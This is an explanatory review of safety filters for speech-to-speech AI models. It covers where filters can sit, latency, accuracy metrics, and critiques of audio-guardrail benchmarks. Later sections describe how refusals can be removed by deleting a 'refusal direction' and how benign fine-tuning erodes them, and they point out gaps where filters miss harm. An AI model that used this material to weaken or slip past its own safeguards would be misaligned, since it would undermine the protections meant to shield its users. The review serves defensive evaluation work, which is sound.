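# Guardrail layers in end-to-end speech models: how input and output filters interact and how they are evaluated

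## Speech-to-speech models and the places where a filter can sit

A speech-to-speech model is a neural network that takes speech audio as input and produces a spoken reply, without passing a transcript between separate systems. Companies use these models in phone assistants, customer-service lines, language tutors and live translation. Users sometimes ask for dangerous things, and the models sometimes produce harmful speech that nobody asked for, so developers add guardrails, which detect or stop unsafe content while the system is running. Many guardrails are filters, which are classifiers that label speech as safe or unsafe and are often much smaller than the model they guard. An input filter classifies what the user says and can stop the model from answering. An output filter classifies what the model says and can cut it off. Either kind can use a transcript of the audio (a transcript filter)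 or the sound itself (a waveform filter).

Current live voice models come from OpenAI, Google and xAI, among others. GPT-Live has powered ChatGPT's voice feature since July 2026, and more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice or dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) presented Gemini 3.8 Live in mid-September in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. Google launched its successor, Gemini 4 Live, at the start of December, according to GadgetBond's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). xAI's Grok Voice 3.0, released in October, handles voice in Tesla cars and customer support for Starlink, according to GadgetBond's *xAI launches Grok Voice 3.0 with faster real-time AI conversations* (2026).

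### From three systems to one

Earlier voice systems were mostly cascades, chains of three separate parts. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech, a text model of the same kind that answers typed questions writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound. The original ChatGPT voice feature worked this way. To detect when the user has finished, a cascade usually relies on voice activity detection, a small program that checks from moment to moment whether anybody is talking and treats a long enough silence as the end of the turn.

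*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes three drawbacks of this chained design. Each part waits for the one before it, and the delays add up to several seconds. The intermediate text loses information beyond the words themselves, such as emotion, accent and noises in the room. The chain is also designed for people speaking one at a time, although overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20% of spoken time.

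The speech-to-speech model Moshi is a useful example because its developer, the laboratory Kyutai, published how it works. A language model operates on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Moshi applies the same method to speech, using a component named Mimi to turn sound into tokens and back. Mimi is a neural audio codec that represents each short slice of sound as a small stack of tokens. The first token gives a rough description, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. Kyutai also trained the first token to carry meaning, roughly what the person is saying, while the others fill in how it sounds. A network of about seven billion parameters, which was first trained as a text model, takes in the tokens so far. A smaller network then predicts the next stack, and Mimi converts that stack into sound. The large network needs to run only 12.5 times per second of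 audio, or once every 80 milliseconds (Kyutai, 2024).

GPT-4o, the 2024 model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, brought the single-network approach to a mass-market product. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), one neural network processes all the model's text, audio and image inputs and outputs.

These models still produce some text. At every step, Moshi predicts a piece of text and then the matching audio tokens, a method its developers, Défossez and colleagues, call Inner Monologue. They adopted it because it made the speech more coherent and factual, not for safety reasons. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) contrasts Moshi with SpeechGPT, which writes a stretch of text and then the corresponding speech, and with Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni, which produce text and speech on separate channels with the speech slightly delayed. A model that writes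 its whole answer first lets a filter check the complete text before any speech plays, but Défossez and colleagues rejected that order as incompatible with live conversation because the user has to wait in silence. Moshi's text runs only slightly ahead of its speech, and it covers only Moshi's side of the conversation, since the user's speech enters as audio tokens with no accompanying text.

### How little time there is

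Défossez and colleagues cite an average gap of 230 milliseconds between speakers' turns in conversation, measured over ten languages. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could respond to audio in as little as 232 milliseconds and took 320 milliseconds on average. Moshi's developers measured a response time of about 200 milliseconds in practice.

Any check that must finish before the reply starts adds to this delay. Holding the reply for a 300-millisecond filter would nearly double GPT-4o's average delay. The developer can instead run the filter while the reply plays, but the user may then hear the first words before the filter returns a verdict of "unsafe". At an ordinary speaking rate of two or three words a second, a filter that is half a second late lets through about one word. If the filter needs a full sentence to classify it, the user hears the whole sentence first.

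How much of this a developer can control depends on how the system handles turns. A turn-based model waits for the user to finish, then answers. OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode was turn-based and treated silence as the end of a turn, so a pause for thought or a background noise could trigger a reply too early. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that turn detectors in such systems cut people off if they respond too early and make the assistant sluggish if they respond too late. Turns are convenient for a filter, though, because they mark a moment when the request is complete and the answer has not begun.

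A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, with no fixed turns, so a filter has no set pause between turns in which to run. Moshi tracks two streams of audio, the user's and its own, and generates sound continuously, even if the sound is silence. GPT-Live is also full-duplex, and it decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or use a tool. Uberti and Malkani, engineers at OpenAI, credit its sub-second responses to "minimizing buffering and blocking throughout the system". But a filter has to buffer and block speech to stop it before anyone hears it, so this kind of filtering conflicts directly with fast responses.

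### One request and the places to check it

A caller might ring a pharmacy's voice assistant late at night and ask, slowly and in a flat voice, "How many of my sleeping tablets is too many? And can you order me a refill?" The words could come from a careful patient or a person in danger. OpenAI's developer guides for GPT-Live show fairly concretely where a safeguard could act on such a call.

The earliest place for a filter is the **input audio**, where it can use the speaker's tone, such as a flat voice, as well as the words. With GPT-Live, a developer's server can open a second connection to a running call, which OpenAI calls a sideband, and receive a copy of the incoming and outgoing audio. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* warns that the incoming audio has no timestamps and that receiving a sample does not confirm that the model used it. A sideband filter therefore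 checks the audio that reached the service, which may differ from what the model acted on.

A filter can also check the **input transcript**, which GPT-Live supplies in fragments as the caller talks. A sample fragment in OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* contains only the words "What is" and spans 200 milliseconds. The timings are approximate, and no event marks the end of a turn, so a filter that has received "How many of my sleeping tablets" has to act on half a question or wait for the rest. With OpenAI's turn-based models, available through the Realtime API, a filter can check the finished request before the model responds. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* explains that an application can do this by keeping voice activity detection on but turning off automatic replies, then requesting a response after the check. OpenAI suggests this for moderation when the developer can accept a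 little more delay. An input filter used this way prevents the model from generating an unsafe answer, whereas a filter running alongside a GPT-Live call can only interrupt one.

The **model's internal state**, the numbers that the network computes on its way to each token, lies between input and output. Developers can train the model to refuse, and they can also attach a small detector that reads these numbers. In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Moshi talk to each other and trained small networks on their internal activations. The activations contained information that predicted changes of speaker ahead of time. This shows that a speech model's state can contain usable signs of what is coming before the sound arrives, but the experiment concerned turn-taking and is not evidence that harmful speech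 is as easy to predict. The pharmacy could not use such signs on GPT-Live because, according to the guides, developers get transcripts, audio and tool events but no access to activations.

The **output text stream** is the model's own text, which only some designs produce. A filter on Moshi's Inner Monologue would receive each piece of text slightly before the matching sound. Moshi's developers can lengthen this gap by delaying the audio tokens, which is how they turn the same model into a speech synthesiser. A longer gap would give a filter more time to check the text, but it would also slow the reply. GPT-Live sends out transcript fragments of its own speech, which OpenAI suggests checking for unsupported claims and answers outside the application's scope.

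At the **output audio**, the last point before the caller hears the speech, a waveform filter can catch things that no transcript contains. OpenAI ran one on GPT-4o's speech as the model generated it, to block any voice other than the approved presets. A developer can also hold the audio back at this point. In the procedure OpenAI describes for GPT-Live, the application collects a segment of speech and its transcript, checks the transcript, and plays the original audio only if it passes. If the check fails, times out or has no transcript to work on, the application discards the segment and plays a safe fallback. This would give the pharmacy control over what the caller hears, but the caller would wait longer. A pause may also fall in the middle of an answer, so the filter can approve "It depends on the dose" before the next sentence is available to check. The discarded speech stays in the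 model's record of the conversation, so the model's next remark may build on something the caller never heard.

Without such a buffer, the developer can send GPT-Live a corrective instruction, for example to stop talking and refuse. The instruction can interrupt speech in progress but cannot take back words the caller has already heard. The acknowledgment shows only roughly when the instruction entered the model's context. The application has to mute the playback itself to be sure of silence.

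The refill is a **tool call**, a request from the model for other software to do something. GPT-Live handles the conversation and delegates reasoning and tool use to a text model or to the developer's own software. A custom function, such as the pharmacy's ordering system, runs only when the application's code runs it, and OpenAI advises developers to keep actions that need approval blocked if a check fails or times out. The delay is also easier to hide, because the voice can keep talking while the order waits. This is the firmest checkpoint in the system for irreversible actions, but it has two gaps. Tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search, run automatically. And where the developer supplies the backend, the notice GPT-Live sends when it delegates a task does not contain the request, so the application has to work it out from transcripts that OpenAI cautions may contain mistakes. Stopping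 the voice also does not stop the order, so an assistant can decline a refill aloud while the tablets are on their way.

Finally, a filter can check the **whole session**, which gives it the most context but makes it the last to act. One question about tablets is ambiguous, but the same question four times in ten minutes, with a refill request each time, is much less so. OpenAI runs classifiers over entire Realtime API sessions and can halt a conversation that breaks its rules, according to its *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists a wider range of responses for GPT-Live. The system can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help in text or end the call, and the company can act against accounts that keep abusing the service.

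### The checkpoint that a cascade has

In a cascade the pharmacy's problem would look simpler. The caller's request becomes text before it reaches the text model, and the reply is text before it reaches the synthesiser. Because the synthesiser speaks only the text it receives, a filter can check the whole reply and block any part of it before any sound is produced. This is still a reason to choose a cascade. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, which compares the company's current options, recommends the chained design to developers who want to run policy checks before the text model responds and to generate speech only from an approved answer.

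A speech-to-speech model has no intermediate text stage where a filter can sit, so a text filter needs a transcript made alongside the audio. For GPT-4o, OpenAI transcribed both the user's audio and the model's, then ran its existing text moderation on the transcripts. GPT-Live-1 provides transcripts natively, so developers don't need to add a transcription component, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). In both cases, the speech is not held back until the transcript is ready unless someone builds in that delay.

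In a speech-to-speech system, the model works from the audio while the filter works from the transcript, so a transcription error affects only the filter. If the transcript garbles "sleeping tablets" into something harmless, the filter passes the request, and the model may still interpret it correctly and give an unsafe answer. In a cascade, the text model receives the same wrong word as the filter, so the error usually leads to a confused answer instead. A similar mismatch can occur in the output, because a model's audio may contain sounds, or a voice, that its transcript leaves out.

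Delegation restores part of the old checkpoint. When GPT-Live hands a question to a developer's own text model, the application can check, edit or discard the written result before the voice model receives it. But OpenAI trained GPT-Live to paraphrase such results, so the caller hears a rewording of the text the filter approved. Small talk, acknowledgments and anything else the voice model says on its own never go through the backend.

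The cascade is not necessarily the safer design overall, because its checkpoint covers only words. In the pharmacy call, the most worrying evidence may be the flat voice, which the recogniser discards at the first step.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Wherever a filter sits, it can let something unsafe through or block something safe. Researchers summarise both errors with a few ratios calculated from the same four counts. This table uses invented numbers for a filter that has judged 1,000 spoken requests, 50 of them unsafe.

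| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe requests | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter catches, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of unsafe items that it lets through, 5 of 50, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe items that it blocks, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, 45 of 64, or 70%.

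Precision, unlike the other measures, depends on how common unsafe requests are. If the same filter receives 10,000 requests, 50 of them unsafe, it still catches 45 and still blocks 2% of the safe ones. But that 2% is now 199 false alarms, so precision drops to 18%, and most of the callers the filter cuts off have done nothing wrong. This makes some published figures hard to use. For example, OpenAI reported precision and recall for GPT-4o's voice classifier, but those two numbers alone aren't enough to calculate how often the classifier would interrupt a blameless user.

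Whether to count a fragment, a sentence or an entire call as one item is a question that arises more often with speech filters than with text filters. If a filter with a 2% false alarm rate checks a harmless call thirty times, and its errors are independent, it has about a 45% chance of interrupting at least once. Real errors are seldom independent, since a voice that is misclassified once will tend to be misclassified again, but a rate per fragment and a rate per call are still different measures. For the same reason, it matters whether a score is component-level, describing one filter or model tested alone, or system-level, describing what the user hears when every layer is running.

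## What a filter judges: the words, the voice and the sounds

In the pharmacy call, the caller's flat voice was evidence that a transcript would have left out. A recording gives a filter three kinds of evidence: the words, the voice, and sounds that aren't speech. The voice includes who seems to be talking, such as a child or a well-known politician, and how they talk. For each kind, some unsafe clips have a harmless or empty transcript.

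A recognition error can hide dangerous words from a transcript filter, as in the earlier example where "sleeping tablets" was transcribed as something harmless.

The voice can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable. A flirtatious line that a dating service allows between adults is a child-safety problem in a child's voice. "Voting has moved to Thursday" is a mistake coming from a stranger but a serious deception in an election official's cloned voice. Depending on the tone, "You'll be sorry" can be a joke or a threat.

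Sounds without words, such as a gunshot, a scream or a recording of moaning, may leave a transcript filter with no text to check.

Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, measured how well models detect harm that lies only in the voice. They collected 32,561 English clips and labelled each one by the source of any harm: the words alone (6,953 clips), the voice alone (6,728), both (2,551) or neither (16,329). They also trained a waveform detector, ToxiAlert, on part of the collection. The table shows the percentage of clips each model classified correctly.

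| Category | Source of harm | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ToxiAlert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Voice only | 31 | 62 | 92 |
| Sarcasm | Words only | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Horror | Voice only | 11 | 63 | 98 |
| Horror | Words only | 17 | 26 | 43 |
| Sexual | Voice only | 11 | 23 | 98 |
| Sexual | Words only | 36 | 53 | 55 |

ToxiAlert is excellent at detecting harm in the voice but mediocre at detecting it in the words, so a waveform filter like it would complement a transcript filter but could not replace it. Its best scores probably overstate its ability. To make many of the voice-only clips, Ba and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences that were harmless as text, then had a commercial synthesiser read them in the voices of selected characters. ToxiAlert trained on clips made the same way, so it may partly have learned to recognise those characters. A voice assistant would also have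 little reason to block sarcasm or horror.

### AudioGuard: two filters joined by rules

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) divides the work between a waveform filter, SoundGuard, and a transcript filter, ContentGuard. Both run on the same clip in parallel, and a set of rules turns their scores into a decision.

SoundGuard starts with a network that other researchers trained to tell speakers apart. This network converts the clip into numbers, and a small classifier converts those numbers into a score between 0 and 1 for each cue. The cues include more than 6,000 public figures, a child's voice, and harmful sounds such as gunfire, cries of distress, forced entry and crashes. SoundGuard scores whose voice a clip resembles, but not whether the voice is real or cloned. It also can't name a public figure who isn't on its list. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-4o doesn't need such a list because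 it checks that the output matches the approved voice.

ContentGuard transcribes the clip with Whisper-Large-v3, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI. A small language model called TextGuard then labels the transcript as safe or assigns it to one of 15 unsafe categories, including fraud, self-harm and misinformation. To prepare TextGuard for recognition errors, Kang and colleagues converted its training text into synthetic speech, transcribed that speech, and trained the model on the imperfect transcripts.

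Each rule names the cues and content categories that must appear together. In symbols, rule r applies when

φ_r(s, c) = (s_k ≥ τ_k for every k in S_r) and (c_ℓ ≥ τ_ℓ for every ℓ in C_r)

is true. Here s_k is SoundGuard's score for cue k, c_ℓ is TextGuard's score for category ℓ, and each τ is a threshold. S_r and C_r are the cues and categories that the rule uses.

A voice-cloning service might block any clip that combines a child's voice with sexual content, with both thresholds at 0.5. If SoundGuard scores "child" at 0.82 and TextGuard scores "sexual" at 0.64, the service blocks the clip. If Whisper mistranscribes one word and the "sexual" score drops to 0.41, the rule no longer applies. It wouldn't apply even if SoundGuard's score were 1.0, because a high score from one filter can't make up for a low score from the other. For a gunshot, the developer can leave C_r empty so that the rule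 depends only on the waveform.

This design lets developers change the policy without retraining anything. A podcast host and a voice-cloning service can run the same two filters under different rules, and developers can trace every block to particular scores. The rules can also send a clip for human review. But they cover only the combinations their author thought of.

### How AudioGuard scored

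Kang and colleagues built a benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, to test the system. They collected the published safety policies of more than 20 audio platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord, and used a language model to extract a common list of risks. They then made clips to match these risks, using sound-effect libraries, cloned voices of public figures, children's voices and sentences written by language models.

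An unsafe clip had to pass three checks to stay in the benchmark. Speech-generation services had to accept the request and produce natural, intelligible audio, an off-the-shelf moderation tool had to miss the problem in the transcript, and human reviewers had to agree that the clip clearly broke the policy. The benchmark also includes harmless clips with alarming features, such as sirens in films or sensitive words in a lesson, to provoke false alarms. The full English version has 13,535 clips, and translations extend the spoken part to 17 languages.

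The Speech split pairs risky voices with risky words, and the Non-Speech split contains harmful sounds. The ElevenLabs split, named after a voice-generation company, contains more realistic cases of misuse. Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio models prompted to act as filters. The content score is the share of clips whose words the model correctly labelled safe or unsafe, and the sound score is the share with the right voice or sound label. For the joint score, a clip with speech counts only if both labels are right, while a clip without speech needs only the right sound label.

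| Split | Score | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio | AudioGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Content | 0.934 | 0.846 | 0.936 |
| Speech | Sound | 0.357 | 0.289 | 0.832 |
| Speech | Joint | 0.357 | 0.289 | 0.832 |
| Non-Speech | Sound | 0.573 | 0.452 | 0.875 |
| Non-Speech | Joint | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.876 |
| ElevenLabs | Content | 0.902 | 0.876 | 0.959 |
| ElevenLabs | Sound | 0.732 | 0.400 | 0.790 |
| ElevenLabs | Joint | 0.732 | 0.400 | 0.890 |

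On the Speech split, Gemini 3 is about as good as TextGuard at judging the words, but it gives the right voice label for only about one clip in three. A developer who tested Gemini 3 on content alone would conclude that it was nearly ready to use, and would miss most of the cases where the voice matters.

When Kang and colleagues moved all the thresholds together, average accuracy over the three splits was 0.866 at a threshold of 0.5 and stayed above 0.8 between 0.3 and 0.7, but it fell to 0.358 at 0.1 and 0.404 at 0.9. They report only accuracy, so a developer can't tell from these figures how many extra false alarms would come with a lower miss rate. Training on imperfect transcripts raised TextGuard's content score from 0.902 to 0.936 on the Speech split. Mixing background noise into the clips lowered AudioGuard's joint score from 0.832 to 0.793. Gemini 3's score, which was already much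 lower, barely changed, from 0.357 to 0.355.

AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip on the team's own graphics processor. Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds and GPT-Audio 2.5, but those times include sending the clip over the internet and waiting for the companies' servers. Two smaller open models, Gemma 3n and Audio Flamingo 3, were faster than AudioGuard but much less accurate. AudioGuard's 1.4 seconds is more than four times GPT-4o's average response time, so a live speech system that waited for AudioGuard before every reply would no longer feel like a conversation.

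### Problems with the AudioGuard results

AudioSafetyBench's choice of clips works against transcript filters. The benchmark kept an unsafe clip only if a transcript moderation tool had missed it, so that tool's miss rate on the unsafe clips is 100% by construction. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a transcript would be enough in ordinary traffic. The transcripts often did contain enough evidence for a better classifier, since Gemini 3 and TextGuard both judged the words correctly more than 93% of the time on the Speech split.

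The joint scores are a more serious problem, because some are impossible under the stated rule, which counts a clip only when both labels are right. The joint score therefore can't be higher than either separate score, but on the ElevenLabs split, AudioGuard scores 0.790 for sound and 0.890 jointly. On the Non-Speech split only the sound label counts, so the two scores should be equal, but Gemini 3 scores 0.573 for sound and 0.749 jointly. Kang and colleagues also give two values for SoundGuard on that split, 0.815 in the text and 0.875 in the table.

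Other scores are possible but implausible. On the Speech and ElevenLabs splits, all five rival models have joint scores that match their sound scores to three decimal places. This would require every mistake about the words to fall on a clip whose voice label was also wrong. Audio Flamingo 3 got the words right in 52% of Speech clips and the voice right in 23.5%. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, it would get both right in about 12%, but its joint score is also 23.5%. A simpler explanation is that both columns contain the same measurement for these models.

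The contrast between good content scores and poor voice scores still holds, because it doesn't depend on the joint column. The joint scores, including AudioGuard's average of 0.871 over seven test sets, are not a reliable measure of the share of clips that the complete system gets right.

The comparison with general models is also uneven. The prompt asked them to name the speaker, and the scoring program accepted only answers in an exact format. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes training that model to refuse to identify people by voice, and if GPT-Audio has similar training, some of its failures may be refusals. The prompt also had no line for reporting a gunshot or a scream, so the Non-Speech comparison is hard to interpret. SoundGuard, by contrast, had trained on the kinds of label used to grade it. The size of AudioGuard's lead is therefore uncertain, though these problems don't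 show that a general model is a good voice filter.

All of these are component-level results on recorded clips. No speech-to-speech model was answering anyone while AudioGuard ran.

### Using one model instead

AudioGuard needs two filters, a speech recogniser and a set of handwritten rules. A developer can instead train one model to judge the audio directly. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) does this with Gemma 3n, a small Google model that accepts text, images and sound. It uses four trained add-ons to detect toxicity, sexism, breaches of privacy and prompt injection (text or speech that tries to override the model's instructions).

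Protect's main appeal is its speed. It returned a label for half of the audio inputs within 105 milliseconds and for 95% of them within about 320 milliseconds. It can also write an explanation, but it gives the label first, so a system can block the audio before the explanation is finished.

Avinash and colleagues argue that transcription discards tone, emotion and background sound, which can all be vital to a safety decision, but their training data could not teach Protect to use them. They took labelled text, had a synthesiser read it aloud in various accents and emotions, added background noise to some clips, and copied the labels from the text. An angry reading and a cheerful reading of the same sentence had the same label. This is a sensible way to stop a filter from penalising an accent, but it also trains Protect to ignore tone and judge the words, even though its input is the waveform.

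Because the spoken and written versions have the same labels, comparing them does show how much accuracy Protect loses on speech. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The hypothetical filter in the previous section, with 70% precision and 90% recall, has an F1 of 79%. Like precision, F1 falls when unsafe items are rarer, and the same filter would have an F1 of 31% on the 10,000 requests.

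On unsafe items, the version of Protect that returns only a label had an F1 for toxicity of 82.7% on text and 76.7% on speech. For prompt injection, its F1 fell only from 96.6% to 95.0%. The drop was much larger for privacy, where the version that Avinash and colleagues chose for their comparison with other companies' filters scored 74.7% on text and 50.9% on speech. The original Gemma 3n, without any safety training, scored 50.5% on speech. The comparison with other filters used only text, so it does not show whether Protect is the better filter for audio. Avinash and colleagues also did not try the obvious alternative of transcribing the speech and giving the transcript to Protect's own text filter.

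Two larger single-model guardrails similarly rely on spoken text. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 87.8% on written prompts read aloud by a synthesiser, but 43.7% on MuTox, a set of real speech labelled for toxicity. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost 100% on two sets of spoken attacks and 45.4% on MuTox. Part of this gap comes from the measure. OmniGuard's accuracy on MuTox was 75.4%, which suggests that toxic clips are a minority there and that false alarms pull the F1 down. The two spoken-attack sets are also easy, since a general model without safety training scored 99.8% on them. Still, a developer who looked only at results on synthetic speech would greatly overestimate how well these models perform on real recordings.

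Both models also write out their reasoning, which a human moderator can check. *OmniGuard* acknowledges that this adds delay, which matters more in a live call than in a review of uploaded clips.

NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Audio Dataset is a common test for such filters. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) describes it as spoken versions of adversarial prompts in 23 categories, an audio extension of text datasets such as *AEGIS2.0*. Because the harm is in the words, it is a fair test of whether a filter can follow spoken requests but a poor test of whether it can use a voice. The results fit this description. In the AudioGuard study, AudioGuard, Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio had similar scores on the Nemotron set (0.913, 0.900 and 0.894), although they were far apart on the Speech split. These are joint scores, with the problems described above. GuardReasoner-Omni's larger version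 had an F1 of 80.3% on the Nemotron set, slightly below the 82.4% of a general model with no special safety training.

### Does audio help a model judge a conversation?

All the tests described so far used single clips or prompts. Ivry and Watanabe studied whole conversations, using audio models that take in speech and answer in text to score each conversation's safety from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Each model judged from the audio, a transcript or both, which makes this the most direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence.

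The benchmark in *LALM-as-a-Judge* starts from 100 safe synthetic conversations of three to ten turns. For each turn, GPT-4o wrote unsafe replacements in eight categories of harm, including harassment, deception and self-harm, and at five levels of severity. A synthesiser then spoke each replacement in the original speaker's voice. Each of the resulting 24,000 conversations has exactly one unsafe turn, so any change in a judge's score must come from that turn. Some of these turns are subtle, such as "Go ahead. See what happens.", which the paper's conference slides give as an example of violence.

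Ivry and Watanabe first average a judge's scores at each level of severity. The drop at severity i is Δᵢ = s₀ − sᵢ, where s₀ is the average score for safe conversations and sᵢ is the average at that severity. Sensitivity is the smallest of the five drops, so it describes the level that the judge detects worst. The other main measure counts how many of the ten possible pairs of severity levels the judge puts in the right order. They call this specificity, but that word usually means the share of safe items that a test correctly passes, so "severity ordering" is clearer.

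Suppose a judge gives safe conversations an average of 0.80 and the five unsafe levels 0.72, 0.65, 0.67, 0.45 and 0.30. The drops from the safe average are 0.08, 0.15, 0.13, 0.35 and 0.50. Sensitivity is 0.08, and severity ordering is 0.9 because only levels two and three are in the wrong order. Both measures compare averages, so neither is a miss rate. A filter that blocks individual conversations would also need a threshold.

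Human listeners mostly agreed with the labels. Five people each judged 160 conversations, using both audio and transcript, and marked 97% of those labelled unsafe as unsafe. They caught 90% of the unsafe conversations at the mildest level and all of those from level three upwards. They also marked 15% of the safe conversations as unsafe, perhaps because the task had primed them to look for harm. These disagreements are a reason for caution about the mild labels, where "unsafe" can mean only a hint of negativity.

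Given perfect transcripts, the text-only model Llama 3.1 was the most sensitive judge in the main results, with a sensitivity of 0.457 against 0.280 for the best audio model. GPT-4o had written the harm into the words, so the benchmark favours transcripts, whereas AudioSafetyBench puts them at a disadvantage.

Llama's lead almost disappeared with realistic transcripts. When Whisper-Large supplied the text, Llama's sensitivity fell from 0.457 to 0.282, although Whisper-Large got only about 2% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a few words carry most of the evidence, so a small number of errors can remove it. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Whisper-Base made more than twice as many errors and Llama's sensitivity with its transcripts was no lower, at 0.288. A recogniser's average error rate is evidently a poor guide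 to how well a safety filter will work on its transcripts, so developers have to test the two together.

Adding audio to a transcript helped some judges and not others. Qwen2-Audio's severity ordering improved from 0.667 to 0.800, but its sensitivity barely changed. Audio Flamingo 3's sensitivity was 0.28 with a transcript, with or without audio, and 0.154 with audio alone. MERaLiON, another open model, was most sensitive with audio alone but ordered severity best with only a transcript. Across these models, audio helped most in ordering the severity of hate and deception, where manner of speaking might be expected to matter.

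Adding audio could also make a judge less stable. When Qwen2-Audio worked from the transcript, its sensitivity changed by about 0.03 on average depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. With the audio added, the average change was 0.29. In a real call, such a judge might catch a threat at the start but miss the same threat at the end.

Which models benefit from audio is hard to tell, because the paper's figures disagree. The main text gives Qwen2-Audio a sensitivity of 0.231 with audio and transcript together, but a table that adds three more judges gives −0.114. A negative value means that, at one or more levels of severity, the model rated the unsafe conversations as safer on average than the safe ones. In the same table, MERaLiON is most sensitive with a transcript, not with audio. Both sets of figures show that the effect of audio varies from model to model, but neither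 is reliable enough to use for choosing a model.

Ivry and Watanabe also tried five prompt wordings. Switching between them could change a judge's sensitivity by up to 0.4, which was more than adding or removing the audio did for most of these models. Prompt wording may have affected the AudioGuard comparison too, since Kang and colleagues gave every competing system the same single prompt.

Synthetic speech may have made the measured drops in safety scores slightly smaller. When Ivry and Watanabe replaced a turn in a safe conversation with a synthetic reading of the same words, the judges' safety scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031. Every unsafe turn in the benchmark is synthetic, so the same effect could offset part of the drop caused by unsafe speech. The effect is small compared with Llama's drop of 0.457, but not compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop of 0.07 to 0.08 in the larger table.

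In a final test, Ivry and Watanabe checked whether the audio models used tone at all or only the words. They reversed the audio in 160-millisecond stretches, which makes the words unintelligible but keeps the timing and the rise and fall in loudness. Some of the effects of tone persisted, so the judges were responding to more than words. But wherever tone had a clear effect on sensitivity or severity ordering, it made the judge worse.

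## Safeguards inside the model: trained refusals and internal detectors

The filters in the previous section all run outside the model they guard, but developers can also train the model itself to refuse. This needs no extra system and adds no delay, because the model gives the refusal as its reply.

A refusal depends on three steps. In the pharmacy call, the model must detect the caller's flat voice, recognise that it makes a question about too many tablets more worrying, and act on that, perhaps by asking whether the caller is safe. Each step can fail separately and needs a different fix. For example, a better speech encoder won't help a model that can already identify the flat voice but still states the maximum dose.

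### How far refusals learned in text carry over

Developers build many audio models by taking a language model that already refuses harmful written requests and attaching a speech encoder, which converts sound into activations the language model can use. Whether the combined model refuses harmful spoken requests depends on how much of the earlier refusal training still applies.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for the source of spoken refusals in five such models. They used 588 harmful requests and 588 harmless ones on the same subjects, all read aloud by a synthesiser. At each layer they tested, they averaged the model's activations over the harmful requests (μ_H) and over the harmless ones (μ_B), then calculated the direction from one average to the other:

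r = (μ_H − μ_B) / ‖μ_H − μ_B‖

They then deleted the part of the activations along r and measured how far the start of the answer shifted from openings such as "I'm sorry" towards openings such as "Sure". Their score is the logarithm of the odds of a refusal opening against a compliant one. In Qwen2.5-Omni, deleting the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the average score from 6.85 to −0.25, or from odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of refusal to slightly less than even. Deleting the equivalent direction where the speech encoder feeds the language model changed the score by only 0.013. Deleting a direction calculated from written versions of the requests had 99% as much effect on the spoken ones.

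Qwen2.5-Omni's spoken refusals therefore seem to depend mostly on the part of the network that came from a text model. However, the clips were word-for-word readings of written prompts, so the experiment did not test risks that come from the voice itself. The harmful and harmless requests also differed in phrasing. When Foo and Lee calculated the direction using more naturally worded harmless requests, the effect of deleting it fell from 7.10 to 1.79.

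Inherited refusals are not dependable. A sixth model, the speech-to-speech LLaMA-Omni, refused almost nothing, so Foo and Lee left it out. Further training can also weaken refusals. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three audio models on harmless spoken questions. The models then complied with more harmful requests, in most cases even when the training clips were chosen at random. In the worst case, which used the clips most similar to harmful material, the share of harmful answers rose from under 5% to 87%. The speech encoders stayed frozen, so the language models received the same information about each request but refused less often. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests brought harmful answers back to nearly zero on one of the two tests and reduced them on the other. A pharmacy that fine-tuned an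 open model on its own calls would need to retest the model's refusals.

The broadest comparison of text and speech is *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, April 2026), which has 26,372 items across 22 tasks in English and Chinese, covering safety, fairness and privacy. In the first of its two tiers, the risk is in the words, and each item comes as text, as clean speech and as speech with varied speakers and backgrounds. The table shows English results, in percent, for two tasks from this tier. In the second task, the user asks the model to repeat, format, check or save a secret such as a card number or a password, and any response that contains the secret counts as a leak.

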